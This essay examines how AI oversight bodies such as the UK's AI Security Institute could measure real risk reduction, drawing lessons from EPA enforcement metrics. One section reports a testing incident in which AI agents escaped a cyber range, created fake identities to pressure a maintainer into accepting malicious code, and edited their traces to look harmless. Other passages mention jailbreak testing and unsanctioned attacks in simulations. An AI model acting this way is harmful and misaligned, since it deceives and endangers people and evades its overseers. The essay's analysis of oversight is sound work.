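# How AI oversight bodies could measure whether their oversight reduces risk

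## From activity to risk: what there is to measure

AI oversight bodies check the safety of AI systems that someone else builds. Some are government institutes, some are regulators with legal powers, and others are private evaluators and auditors. They test models, look for flaws, and report how many models they tested and how many flaws they found. These counts don't measure how much safer anyone is. If an institute tests thirty models in a year and finds forty flaws, thirty-nine of the flaws may be trivial. The developer may have left the fortieth unfixed, or its own staff may have been a week away from finding it. Regulators of pollution, tax, workplaces and banks have faced the same difficulty for decades, and what they tried is the best evidence available on how an AI oversight body might measure its effect on risk.

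### Who oversees AI, and what they can compel

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) began work in November 2023. It tests the most capable ("frontier") models before their developers release them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way, but it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee explains that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee counted ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of any power to halt a deployment.

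The American counterpart, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is part of NIST, the standards agency of the Commerce Department, but its staff now also report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that by May 2026 every major US frontier developer took part in its pre-release tests, and that it had completed more than 40 assessments. Participation is voluntary. The White House finalised a framework for the tests in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which the White House and leading companies released in the autumn, is also voluntary. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*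 (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation.

The European Union has gone furthest in making oversight compulsory. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models (Article 91), evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to source code if needed (Article 92), and require a provider to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, withdraw the model from the market (Article 93). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) examines each of these powers. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and Christoph considers its staff small for the job. National authorities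 oversee other AI systems within their borders, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In the United States, the closest equivalent to a frontier regulator is at state level, in California, which is now implementing its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as discussed in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026).

Private evaluators and auditors have only the access a developer grants them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies pick.

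Oversight bodies differ in their powers and access, which limits what each can measure. A regulator that can demand documents can find out whether a developer fixed a flaw. If companies choose which models an institute sees, the institute can report on those but must guess about the rest. An auditor may know a lot about one client but have no right to publish what it knows.

### The chain from budget to harm

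Any measure of oversight falls somewhere on a chain from the body's resources to the harm it exists to prevent. *Performance measurement by regulators* (2016), a guide from the UK's National Audit Office, which audits government spending, divides this chain into inputs (staff, money, equipment), outputs (what the organisation produces) and outcomes (the consequences for people or the environment). It also advises regulators to distinguish their activities, such as inspections, from what those activities deliver, such as decisions.

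A regulator's outcomes need to be split again, because a regulator tries to reduce harm by changing how other organisations behave. The OECD's *Outcome Performance Measures of Environmental Compliance Assurance*, a review of ten countries' environmental enforcement, uses "intermediate outcomes" for improvements in how regulated firms behave and "final outcomes" (also called "end outcomes") for changes in the environment itself. Here is the whole chain for a factory inspection and for a test of an AI model's safeguards, the measures meant to stop the model from doing or enabling harm.

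| Link | Factory inspection | Test of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | An inspector's time and training | Skilled testers, computing power, access to an unreleased model |
| Activity | The inspector examines a metal press | Testers spend two weeks trying to get past the safeguards |
| Output | An order to put a guard on the press | A report to the developer describing a method that works |
| Intermediate outcome | The firm fits the guard and keeps it on | The developer closes the hole, and it stays closed in the next version |
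| End outcome | Fewer crushed hands | Fewer successful attacks that rely on the model's help |

An activity count is a tally from the second or third row, such as inspections made, models tested or flaws found. Any step below that row can fail while the tally keeps rising. The foreman may take the guard back off because it slows the work. The developer may block only the exact wording the testers used, so that a paraphrase still works. Even a complete repair does little if the attacker can switch to another model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are hard to control once their developers release them.

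Intermediate outcomes are attractive measures because they are closer to the harm than activity is and easier to observe than the harm itself. Jonathan Ayto's *Still the Poor Cousin* (2026), a paper on how New Zealand's government talks about regulation, gives road safety as the example. Vehicle speeds, drunk driving and seat belt use lie between the number of speed cameras and the number of deaths, and an agency can report on all of them. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, measures intermediate outcomes by asking a sample of organisations what they did as a result of an inspection. An AI institute could already ask developers the same question, though it would be relying on their word.

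Decades of crash records link seat belts to survival. There is much less evidence that a particular AI safeguard prevents real attacks, so a repair to a safeguard is a weaker sign of safety than a fastened seat belt.

### Risk, and the world without the inspector

Oversight aims at harm that has mostly not happened yet, so the bottom row of the table has to include risk as well as injuries. In its simplest form, risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, added up over the harms in question. Risk reduction is then a difference between two worlds:

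risk reduction = risk without the oversight − risk with the oversight

The first term is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the oversight. No one can observe it. The risk before the oversight began is observable and easy to use instead, but doing so can give badly wrong results.

Suppose a flaw in a model creates a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of an attack that would kill 500 people, an expected loss of 0.5 lives a year. An institute finds the flaw, the developer repairs it, and the chance drops to 1 in 4,000, or 0.125 expected deaths a year. A before-and-after comparison gives a reduction of 0.375 expected deaths. But suppose the developer's own security team would have found the flaw midway through the year without any help, bringing the year's chance down to 1 in 2,000. The counterfactual loss is then 0.25 expected deaths, so the institute's contribution is a reduction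 of 0.125, a third of the before-and-after estimate.

The same error can also make useful oversight look like failure. Suppose next year's model is far more capable, and would carry an expected loss of 1.0 lives without oversight and 0.6 with it. Someone who looks only at the trend will see risk rise from 0.125 to 0.6 and conclude that the institute is failing, even though it prevented more harm than it did the year before. Because AI capabilities are rising so fast, this second mistake may be more common than the first.

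AI testers already use counterfactual reasoning on a smaller scale. They measure "uplift", the difference between what a person can do with a model's help and what the same person could do without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites public comment on draft guidance for measuring it. Judging an institute requires a similar comparison between outcomes with and without the institute. This is harder because testers can withhold a model from half the volunteers in a study, but nobody can easily create a comparison group by withholding AISI from part of Britain. Attribution, the work of showing how much of a change the oversight caused, depends on methods researchers have used to get around such problems in other fields.

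### Why agencies had to start showing results

For most of their history, regulators reported what they did. Malcolm Sparrow (2008), in *Puzzles of measurement*, explains that this comes naturally because agencies organise themselves around functions such as enforcement, or around programmes and processes. Work organised this way produces counts that agencies can report as performance, such as the number of worksites visited, the value of fines and the number of shipping containers searched. Officials like these numbers to be large and preferably growing, and dividing them by staff or budget makes them look like measures of productivity.

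Sparrow objects that an agency whose purpose is to reduce harm should account for its work in terms of harm. He puts the citizen's demand this way: "If your business is harm-control, show me harms you have controlled." The regulated firms are also entitled to know that regulation achieved something, since they bear its cost. Sparrow attributes the difficulty of showing this to how agencies are organised as much as to statistics. An agency that does not arrange its work around specific concentrations of harm will struggle to say what happened to any of them. For an AI institute, this suggests that a team that exists to run evaluations will report evaluations, while a team whose job is to make it harder to use AI in, say, attacks on hospital networks can at least be asked whether it has done so.

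The U.S. Congress had taken up the demand fifteen years earlier in the *Government Performance and Results Act of 1993*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Government Performance and Results Act (GPRA)*, people at the time regarded the Act as a watershed, the first statute to require most federal agencies to set goals, measure performance and report to Congress. Congress changed it substantially in 2010. The 1993 Act defines an output measure as the "tabulation, calculation, or recording of activity or effort" and an outcome measure as an assessment of a programme's results against its intended purpose. Agencies had to plan for both, explain any goal they missed, and name the outside factors that could affect their success.

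The Act's definition of an outcome measure includes no method for separating a programme's results from changes that would have happened anyway. Elsewhere, the Act does require a counterfactual. An agency that wanted a waiver from administrative rules had to compare the improvement it expected with the performance it projected without the waiver. Another provision suits AI oversight fairly well. If an agency could not express a goal in numbers, the White House budget office could let it describe in words a "minimally effective" programme and a "successful" one, precisely enough for an independent reader to tell which it had achieved. An institute guarding against an attack that has never occurred could write such a description now.

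Legislation did not end the habit of counting activity in America or elsewhere. Ayto quotes New Zealand's auditor-general complaining in 2023 about reports that show "how busy public organisations have been" but not what they achieved.

### Why regulators find it hard

The National Audit Office examined what makes it hard for British regulators to measure their performance. The first obstacle it identified is partial control. A regulator achieves its outcomes through the firms it regulates, so its performance consists largely of influence, which is difficult to observe. It can check whether a firm has followed an order. It is harder to check whether fining that firm has deterred others, because the effect is spread across firms the regulator never visited.

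Several regulatory actions affect any one outcome, and so do events unrelated to the regulator. In AI, these events would include a rival's release or a change in what attackers want.

Harm can also be hard to measure because it surfaces late. British banks mis-sold payment protection insurance on a huge scale, and the size of the problem became clear only over time. Complaints were a poor guide to how banks were selling at the time, because a complaint might concern a sale made long before. AI incident reports could mislead in the same way if months pass between a misuse and its discovery.

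The National Audit Office rejects the option of a regulator publishing only the end outcome, because that figure would show little about whether the regulator had made any difference. It also notes that successful work can be invisible in the total when new risks arrive as fast as old ones go. Rising AI capability creates the same problem.

It makes the modest recommendation that regulators map how their activities lead through intermediate outcomes to their objectives, and mark each link as strong, moderate or weak. In 2010 the office did something similar with Ofcom, the communications regulator, and scored each performance measure from 1 (mostly the regulator's doing) to 3 (mostly other factors). The scores were judgements and don't prove cause, but they do at least stop an agency from taking credit for results that are mostly due to other factors.

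### Accounting to the public and learning what works

Robert Behn, in *Why Measure Performance?*, lists eight reasons to measure a public agency's performance, from budgeting to celebrating success, and argues that no single measure suits them all. Two of these reasons matter most for oversight. Parliaments and the public want to evaluate how well the agency is performing, while its own staff need to learn why something is or isn't working. The OECD similarly found no universal best set of indicators for environmental enforcement, because the value of each indicator depends on whether the purpose is internal assessment or external accountability.

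The two uses can undermine each other. One example is the rate at which an institute's testers break a model's safeguards. To learn from this rate, the institute should have its best testers attack the weakest points and record every failure, so a high rate means the testers are good at their job. Publishing the rate as a yearly score changes the incentives. The institute has a reason to test gently if readers take a high rate as a sign of danger, and a reason to count one flaw as several if they take it as a sign of hard work. Developers who dislike the publicity can also decline to share their next model, at least where sharing is voluntary. The National Audit Office warns of this general effect when an organisation uses one indicator as both a measure and a target.

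A figure meant for the public should be measured the same way each year so that people can compare results. But such a figure has drawbacks for the oversight body's staff, because developers can prepare for a fixed test, and a single rate does not show which safeguard failed or why.

Part of the answer is to keep some measures confidential. Ayto argues that some regulatory measures work better for learning than as public targets, and that agencies should occasionally keep one confidential, for instance when it would reveal whom they plan to inspect. A detailed record of working attacks on AI models belongs in that category. Agencies can still be held accountable for confidential measures, since the 1993 Act let them put properly classified parts of their performance plans in a separate appendix. But Behn warns that almost any performance measure "can and will be used to evaluate" the agency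 that collects it. An institute that logs the flaws it missed, even if only to learn from them, should therefore expect a legislator or journalist to use the log one day to judge its performance.

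## What AI oversight bodies report about their own results

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, AISI's parent department, summed up the institute's work in the year to March 2026 mostly by listing what it had built and done. According to the *DSIT annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026), AISI had tested more than 30 leading models, had more than 100 technical staff, had agreed terms of access with the main frontier developers and had published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Staff are an input, and the tests, agreements and report are outputs. The department also called Inspect, AISI's free software for running model tests, an international reference point. That claim does describe a change in what other people do, but the department did not quantify it.

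One of the department's outcomes, "technology you can trust", covers AISI. That outcome's only key indicator is the percentage of adults who say they encountered potentially harmful content or behaviour online in a four-week period. This may be a sensible measure for online safety law, but it would barely change if AISI prevented a catastrophe or closed, because AISI works mainly on cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, and AI systems that escape human control. The department also doesn't name advanced AI in any of the ten principal risks on its register. The department says it is updating its indicators to fit its current outcomes better.

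The National Cyber Security Centre, another part of government, has a figure much closer to AISI's purpose, because it concerns a harm that AISI exists to reduce. The prime minister told MPs that the centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The figure can't be used to measure AISI's performance, because attacks can rise while AISI does good work, and victims may also have become better at recognising AI's part in an attack.

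Even the number of models tested is hard to use. In October 2025 an MP asked the department to assess how compulsory pre-release testing would affect the risk to the public. The AI minister noted in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), that AISI had tested over 30 models since November 2023. AISI's director gave the total as "more than 30" in December, and the department used the same words for the total at the end of March. Outsiders can't tell from these figures whether AISI tested one model or ten in those five months.

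The institute has had this habit from the start. In February 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it advertised 22 partner organisations and two dozen researchers with "over 165 years of combined experience". That was reasonable for a new body with little else to count, but it is less reasonable after three years.

### Looking for changes in other people's behaviour

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes three ways the institute expects to have an effect: informing policymakers, turning research findings into standards and protocols, and working with developers to make their models safer. Each should produce an intermediate outcome that an evaluator could look for.

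The clearest case on the policy route is a letter AISI sent to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026. AISI warned him that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them. It also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The next day Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee and announced four principles for international talks, including independent checks on developers. So AISI's advice shaped what the prime minister said in public, but the four principles have not yet made any model safer. It is harder to say how much of the change was due to AISI, because in Byrne's transcript Burnham credits both AISI and his conversations with AI companies and other leaders.

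The evidence on standards is that others have adopted AISI's tools. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use AISI's Inspect. But a shared tool improves safety only if its users find more serious flaws than they would have found with their own tools, and someone then fixes those flaws.

The third route, through developers, leads most directly to lower risk, but little has been published about it. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) says AISI "uncovered and helped fix critical vulnerabilities", one of the ten achievements it lists. It gives numbers for the vulnerabilities found, but not for those fixed. Tests of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new "universal jailbreaks", which are methods that get past a model's safeguards on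 almost any request. A separate exercise with the security company Grey Swan identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own using software tools.

The 62,000 total and the dozens of weaknesses found with OpenAI and Anthropic count very different things. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* mentions 22 anonymised models, 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards and more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, which looks like the exercise that produced the first total. If so, about 3.4% of the attempts succeeded, and the 62,000 are successful attempts, not separate weaknesses. A weakness that a thousand people exploited would be counted a thousand times. The dozens could easily matter more than the 62,000.

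On fixes, the best official statement is a parliamentary answer from March 2026. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told MPs that AISI had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities which labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release. This is a real intermediate outcome, and the minister put it on the parliamentary record. It is also impossible to check from outside. A reader would want to know at least:

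- how many flaws AISI reported, how serious they were, and how many the developers left open
- whether AISI tested the repairs itself or took the developer's word
- whether the repairs survived into the next model
- how many of the flaws the developer's own testers had already found or were about to find.

Anonymised results make all of this harder, since nobody can match a flaw to a model and try it again later.

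AISI says in its research agenda that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. This clearly justifies keeping the attacks themselves secret, but it is a much less convincing reason to withhold totals. An attacker would learn almost nothing useful from the number of serious flaws that developers fixed last year or the median time they took. A low repair rate might encourage attackers to keep looking, but AISI could address that by publishing the figures a year late.

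### The American, European and international bodies

AISI has far more money than its American counterpart, which was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in July 2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put total government backing for AISI at £360 million, compared with about $10 million for CAISI in 2026. Funding is an input rather than a result, and the two figures cover different periods, but the gap is large enough to limit what CAISI can do on its own.

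The count of more than 40 completed assessments is the nearest American equivalent to AISI's 30 models. It is even harder to interpret because the government has not published its testing framework, so readers can't tell what a model must do to pass or whether failing is possible. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out in October that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to see it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

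CAISI has published some findings, including a July 2026 joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The assessment found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability, according to the AI Security Institute's *Blog*. Such findings help governments judge the danger, but they don't measure what either institute did to reduce it. The same is true of much of AISI's best-known work. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) cited AISI's estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Part of AISI's work, like a weather service's, should be judged by whether its warnings are accurate and early enough to use, rather than by whether it reduces the danger.

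The EU AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, so it has not had time to build a yearly record. Unlike AISI, which has to ask providers to cooperate, the office can use its legal powers to make demands. It could report how many of those demands providers met and check their answers itself. But it may instead report the number of information requests and compliance dialogues, because these are easier to count.

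The institutes also work through an international network, which its members renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members have jointly tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity, and met in Seoul in July 2026 to agree on good practice in evaluation. The tests and the meeting are outputs. The corresponding intermediate outcome would be that members change how they test, or that two institutes reach the same result on a model when they previously would not have.

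| Body | What it or its government reports | Place on the chain | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Over 100 technical staff | Input | Whether they work on the largest risks |
| AISI | More than 30 models tested | Output | Which models, how many each year, and how many it missed |
| AISI | Access agreements and a trends report | Output | Whether the agreements hold under pressure, and who acted on the report |
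| AISI | Dozens of safeguard flaws, plus 62,000 vulnerabilities in agents | Output | How serious they were and how many were duplicates |
| AISI | Other bodies' use of Inspect | Between output and intermediate outcome | Whether their testing improved |
| AISI | "A large number" of flaws fixed before release | Intermediate outcome | The number, who checked, and whether the repairs lasted |
| AISI's department | Share of adults who met harmful content online | End outcome, but mostly for other harms | Almost everything about AISI's effect |
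| CAISI | More than 40 assessments | Output | The standard applied, and what developers changed |
| EU AI Office | Enforcement powers in force since August 2026 | Input | How often it uses them, and what providers do in response |
| International network | Joint tests and agreed practices | Output | Whether members test differently as a result |

### What voluntary access does to the numbers

AISI's results depend on which models it can access. Computer Weekly reported that in 2024 the Commons science committee was "concerned" by suggestions that AISI had been unable to test unreleased models, and wanted the government to confirm which models the institute had tested.

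Access later improved, but AISI lost some of it in September 2026. Early that month Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to some American organisations without giving it to AISI. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, noted that this was the first time AISI had not taken part in pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The Next Web's *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (2026) traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and quoted an official who called this existing policy for every new frontier model. Two days before the report, the two companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which were reportedly also affected.

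Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House had reversed its position by 11 October, after lobbying by the British AI minister. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the two press reports. But AISI already had no access to Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, so the interruption for that model lasted at least a month.

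An interruption like this distorts any count of flaws. If AISI sees fewer models, it finds fewer flaws, and a reader who has only the total may conclude that models have become safer. The total would be more informative alongside the share of that year's frontier models that AISI tested before launch. Suppose developers release twelve such models and AISI tests nine. If the developers or a foreign government chose which three went untested, those three might well be the most dangerous, and results from the other nine can't show how safe they are.

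Dependence on goodwill could also affect what AISI feels free to publish, though there is some evidence that it hasn't stopped AISI from publishing findings unwelcome to a company. On 28 September, four days into the interruption, AISI reported on its blog that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

It is easier, though, to report that a model behaved badly than to report that a developer refused AISI's request for a fix. Reporting a refusal embarrasses the company and shows that the institute lacks influence. Neither Beaumont nor Narayan says how many flaws developers left unfixed. There may be very few, but an institute that relies on the same companies for next year's access has a strong reason not to publish the number, and its minister has little reason to ask for it.

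Parliament has been able to put some pressure on AISI, though with delays. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that a meeting it had requested in July was still unconfirmed after almost two months. AISI gave evidence to the committee on 13 October.

### The tests that reached real people

The AI Security Institute (AISI) itself created a risk in July 2026 during a routine comparison of two "cyber ranges", simulated networks on which AI agents attempt an attack. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent left the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI catalogued 19 such actions.

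In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent messages and files to strangers, and one agent left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and materials it left behind.

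Overall, 10 of the 122 runs were bad, or about 8%, but the rate differed widely between models. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs were bad, about one in five, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. Even these rates should be treated with caution because the runs were not independent, as agents were using what other agents had left behind. AISI adds that most of the actions came from a single sustained line of activity.

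AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse so that it could find the most the models could do. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the task appear to have no solution within the permitted limits. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, and there was no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. AISI admits that it did not revisit its decision on internet access quickly enough as models improved.

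AISI reports that it stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert on 28 July. The behaviour had begun on 25 July. A performance table that gave only the one-hour containment time would be accurate but flattering, because the incident had gone undetected for up to three days.

AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm, though AISI concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on alert humans. Narayan listed the incident for Parliament alongside those at OpenAI and Anthropic, companies that AISI tests.

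A measure of AISI's effect has to subtract risks of this kind, which belong in the term for risk *with* the oversight in the previous section's formula. To use invented numbers, if the malicious code had a 1-in-50 chance of getting through and would then have caused £20 million of damage, the expected loss was £400,000, even though nothing happened. If AISI's other tests that month cut expected losses by £1 million, its net contribution was £600,000. Real numbers would be very uncertain. An activity count has a more basic flaw, because it adds all 122 runs to the year's total, including the 10 that put strangers at risk.

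The incident could arguably also be counted as a benefit of AISI's work. AISI says that this is the behaviour it exists to uncover, and that it disclosed its findings so that other evaluators could learn from them. This argument has some force, because the behaviour was new and other testers used similar settings. However, in its September work on GPT-6 Astra, AISI found unsanctioned attacks in simulations, without involving real targets. The July incident may have prompted that study, so the two aren't fully separate, but the later result suggests that AISI could have learned much of the same lesson at less risk to the public. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* also says the institute was founded so that the country would not be "caught off guard" by progress in AI, yet AISI says it did not anticipate the extent or severity of what the agents did.

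AISI promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, and said it would audit its past evaluations for similar behaviour. It also planned to have METR, a non-profit evaluator, review the incident independently. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Someone outside AISI needs to assess whether those controls now work, just as AISI assesses developers' controls.

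### Two judgements of AISI

Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI "highly effective", citing the dozens of vulnerabilities it found, the spread of its tools and its success in recruiting skilled people into government for less than industry pays. They add that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, partly in recognition of its success. Burnham calls it a global asset, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calls its work "invaluable".

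Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asks whether the arrangement is still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grow. The committee that praised AISI's work also wants the gap in legal powers over model access closed, which is a strong point after the events of September. Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves think AISI can no longer take its access for granted and should develop roles beyond pre-release testing.

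The favourable judgement is mostly about the quality and quantity of AISI's work, and good evidence supports it. The doubts are mostly about whether a voluntary body can gain access and make companies act when they don't want to, which even an institute with excellent testers can fail to do.

Neither side has shown how much risk AISI has removed. It has probably removed some, since the government says developers fixed many of the flaws AISI found before the public could reach them, and the developers' own staff are unlikely to have caught every one in time. But the published figures don't distinguish between a few minor loopholes and a serious route to a biological weapon.

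## Activity counts and estimated benefits: the record of environmental enforcement

Most of what AISI reports about itself would be familiar to an environmental regulator. The enforcement office of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has published yearly counts of inspections and cases since at least the 1990s, and has spent much of that time looking for better measures. Auditors have repeatedly examined that search, so its problems are well documented.

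### Why a count can rise for bad reasons

The number of violations an agency finds in a year is roughly a product of three things:

violations found = inspections × share of inspected sites breaking the rules × chance that the inspector notices

Suppose an agency inspects 1,000 sites, a fifth of them are breaking the rules, and inspectors notice half of the violations. The agency finds 100 violations. The next year it could find 200 by inspecting twice as many sites, or because twice as many sites broke the rules. It could also find 200 with the same number of inspections and no change in compliance, by visiting only sites with bad records. If its work succeeds and the share of violators drops to a tenth, the same 1,000 inspections find 50 violations, and its annual report shows enforcement falling by half.

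The choice of targets has a large effect on case counts. The EPA concluded more enforcement cases in the 2006 financial year than in any other year. According to *Resource Constraints, Leadership Decisions, and Workforce Culture Led to a Decline* (2021), a report by the agency's independent Office of Inspector General, 42% of those cases came from one campaign about air pollution from large livestock operations. Such cases made up less than 1% of the total over the next twelve years. The office left 2006 out of its trends because including it would have made the later decline look too steep.

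Dollar totals are even more erratic. The EPA's 2016 results included a single case against Volkswagen worth $17.8 billion in penalties and required spending. Penalties may also come years after the inspections that led to them. For both reasons, a year's fines are a poor measure of inspectors' work that year.

A falling count is just as hard to interpret, because either successful deterrence or a shortage of resources can reduce the number of cases. The EPA's inspections, cases and most of its enforcement results declined between 2007 and 2018, and the EPA Office of Inspector General found that the main cause was a shortage of money and staff. Between 2006 and 2018, enforcement funding fell by 18% and enforcement staff by 21%, while the regulated industries grew. The auditors identified the cause using budgets, interviews and a staff survey, and could not have done so from the case counts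 alone.

### What the auditors found in 2005

The main goal of the EPA's enforcement office is to get as many firms as possible to obey environmental law. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Performance Measures Do Not Effectively Track Compliance Outcomes* (2005) sorted the office's published measures into outputs, intermediate outcomes and end outcomes. Of the 13 measures in the office's 2004 annual report, 11 were outputs, two were intermediate outcomes and none was an end outcome. Of the 33 measures in its press release that year, 25 were outputs and eight were intermediate outcomes.

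Between 1999 and 2004, the office set goals for 95 measures and met 85 of them (89%), often comfortably. The 85 include a few whose results had not yet come in. None of the measures was a compliance rate, so the office could not say what share of the firms covered by a rule obeyed it. The auditors concluded that it "does not know if compliance is actually going up or down". An agency that sets a goal for the number of investigations can meet it every year by opening enough of them.

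Readers also had trouble following most measures over time. The office used or planned 69 different measures between 1999 and 2005, and 46 of them appeared in only one year. Only two appeared six years in a row: the number of inspections, and the pounds of pollution that settlements required polluters to cut.

The office planned 16 measures for 2005. The auditors found that 15 of them relied on unverified estimates or on what regulated firms said about themselves. The other was the number of inspections and investigations. One of the 15 was the share of firms using the EPA's online help centres that said they now understood the rules better, with a target of 75%.

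The EPA replied that eight of the 16 were actual counts. It had a point about measures such as the percentage of concluded cases that required a polluter to cut pollution, because officials can count settlement terms without estimating. The EPA Office of Inspector General stood by its finding, because settlements record what firms agreed to do and nobody had checked that they did it. Both arguments are sound, but the second matters more to people who live near the polluters.

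The office did better in a dispute about percentages. It planned to report the share of inspected firms that took corrective action, and the auditors objected that this share could rise while the number of corrective actions fell. The office answered that the number of actions could double from 1,000 to 2,000 while the number of firms taking them rose only from 20 to 21. The auditors finally advised the office to report both the share of firms and the number of actions.

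Several experts told the auditors that the office was nonetheless an international leader in measuring enforcement, and one said that no other federal programme measured outcomes at all. The office also knew its weaknesses. A year earlier it had asked the inspector general for help with two of them, and it was annoyed to receive an audit instead. It had wanted to know how to reflect the danger of different pollutants and how to produce more compliance rates without taking inspectors away from known serious violators.

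### How the EPA estimates pounds of pollution

"Pounds of pollution reduced" sounds like an end outcome. When the EPA settles a case, its engineers start with what the plant emitted before the case and subtract what they expect it to emit once new control equipment is working:

predicted benefit = emissions before the case − expected emissions with the equipment working

The EPA counts a case's estimated benefit when the case concludes. In 2018, for instance, MarkWest Energy Partners agreed to spend an estimated $2.6 million on equipment to cut emissions at its facilities in two states. The EPA estimated that the company's corrective actions would prevent the release of more than 1.4 million pounds of volatile organic compounds a year.

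The agency defended this method to the EPA Office of Inspector General. The equipment is rarely of a new type, so engineers can predict its effect with some confidence. Courts can enforce the deadlines in a settlement, professional engineers certify that the company has met them, and companies typically submit performance test results.

These are good reasons to trust the prediction, but measuring the benefit also requires checking emissions after the equipment has been running for a while and estimating what would have happened without the case. For example, a hypothetical plant emits 100,000 pounds a year and is fitted with a filter that should catch 90% of it, so the agency records a benefit of 90,000 pounds. If the filter is broken for a fifth of the year, the actual reduction is 72,000 pounds. If the owner would also have installed the same filter in July anyway, the case is responsible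 only for the first six months of that reduction, or about 36,000 pounds.

Earlier audits gave reason to doubt that settlements always worked as planned. In 2001 the EPA's inspector general found that the agency's regional offices did not always check adequately whether polluters were complying with their settlements. In 2004 the inspector general found that the agency had not tracked actual outcomes in its oil refinery programme, and that its own delays might have postponed the pollution cuts.

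The auditors recommended a pilot project to check estimated and self-reported results, and clear labels on the figures in the meantime. The EPA agreed, but warned that strictly requiring recorded measurements would set "an impossibly high standard" and discourage agencies from trying to measure outcomes. Checking a sample would be enough, although the objection would be strong if the agency had to monitor every plant. If checks on 50 settlements found that they had delivered 80% of the predicted cuts on average, the agency could keep making cheap estimates and multiply them by 0.8.

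Even an accurate total would treat every pound of pollution alike. From 2012 to 2019, the EPA's cases led to commitments to keep an estimated 42,000 pounds of mercury out of the air, and 185,000 pounds of lead and 860 million pounds of sediment out of water. Sediment outweighs the two poisons together by nearly 3,800 to one, so an office that wanted a bigger total would pursue sediment cases. When the EPA Office of Inspector General asked for more context in 2021, the EPA answered that ranking pollutants by risk is difficult and might confuse the public. Reporting mercury, lead and sediment separately would avoid most of that difficulty.

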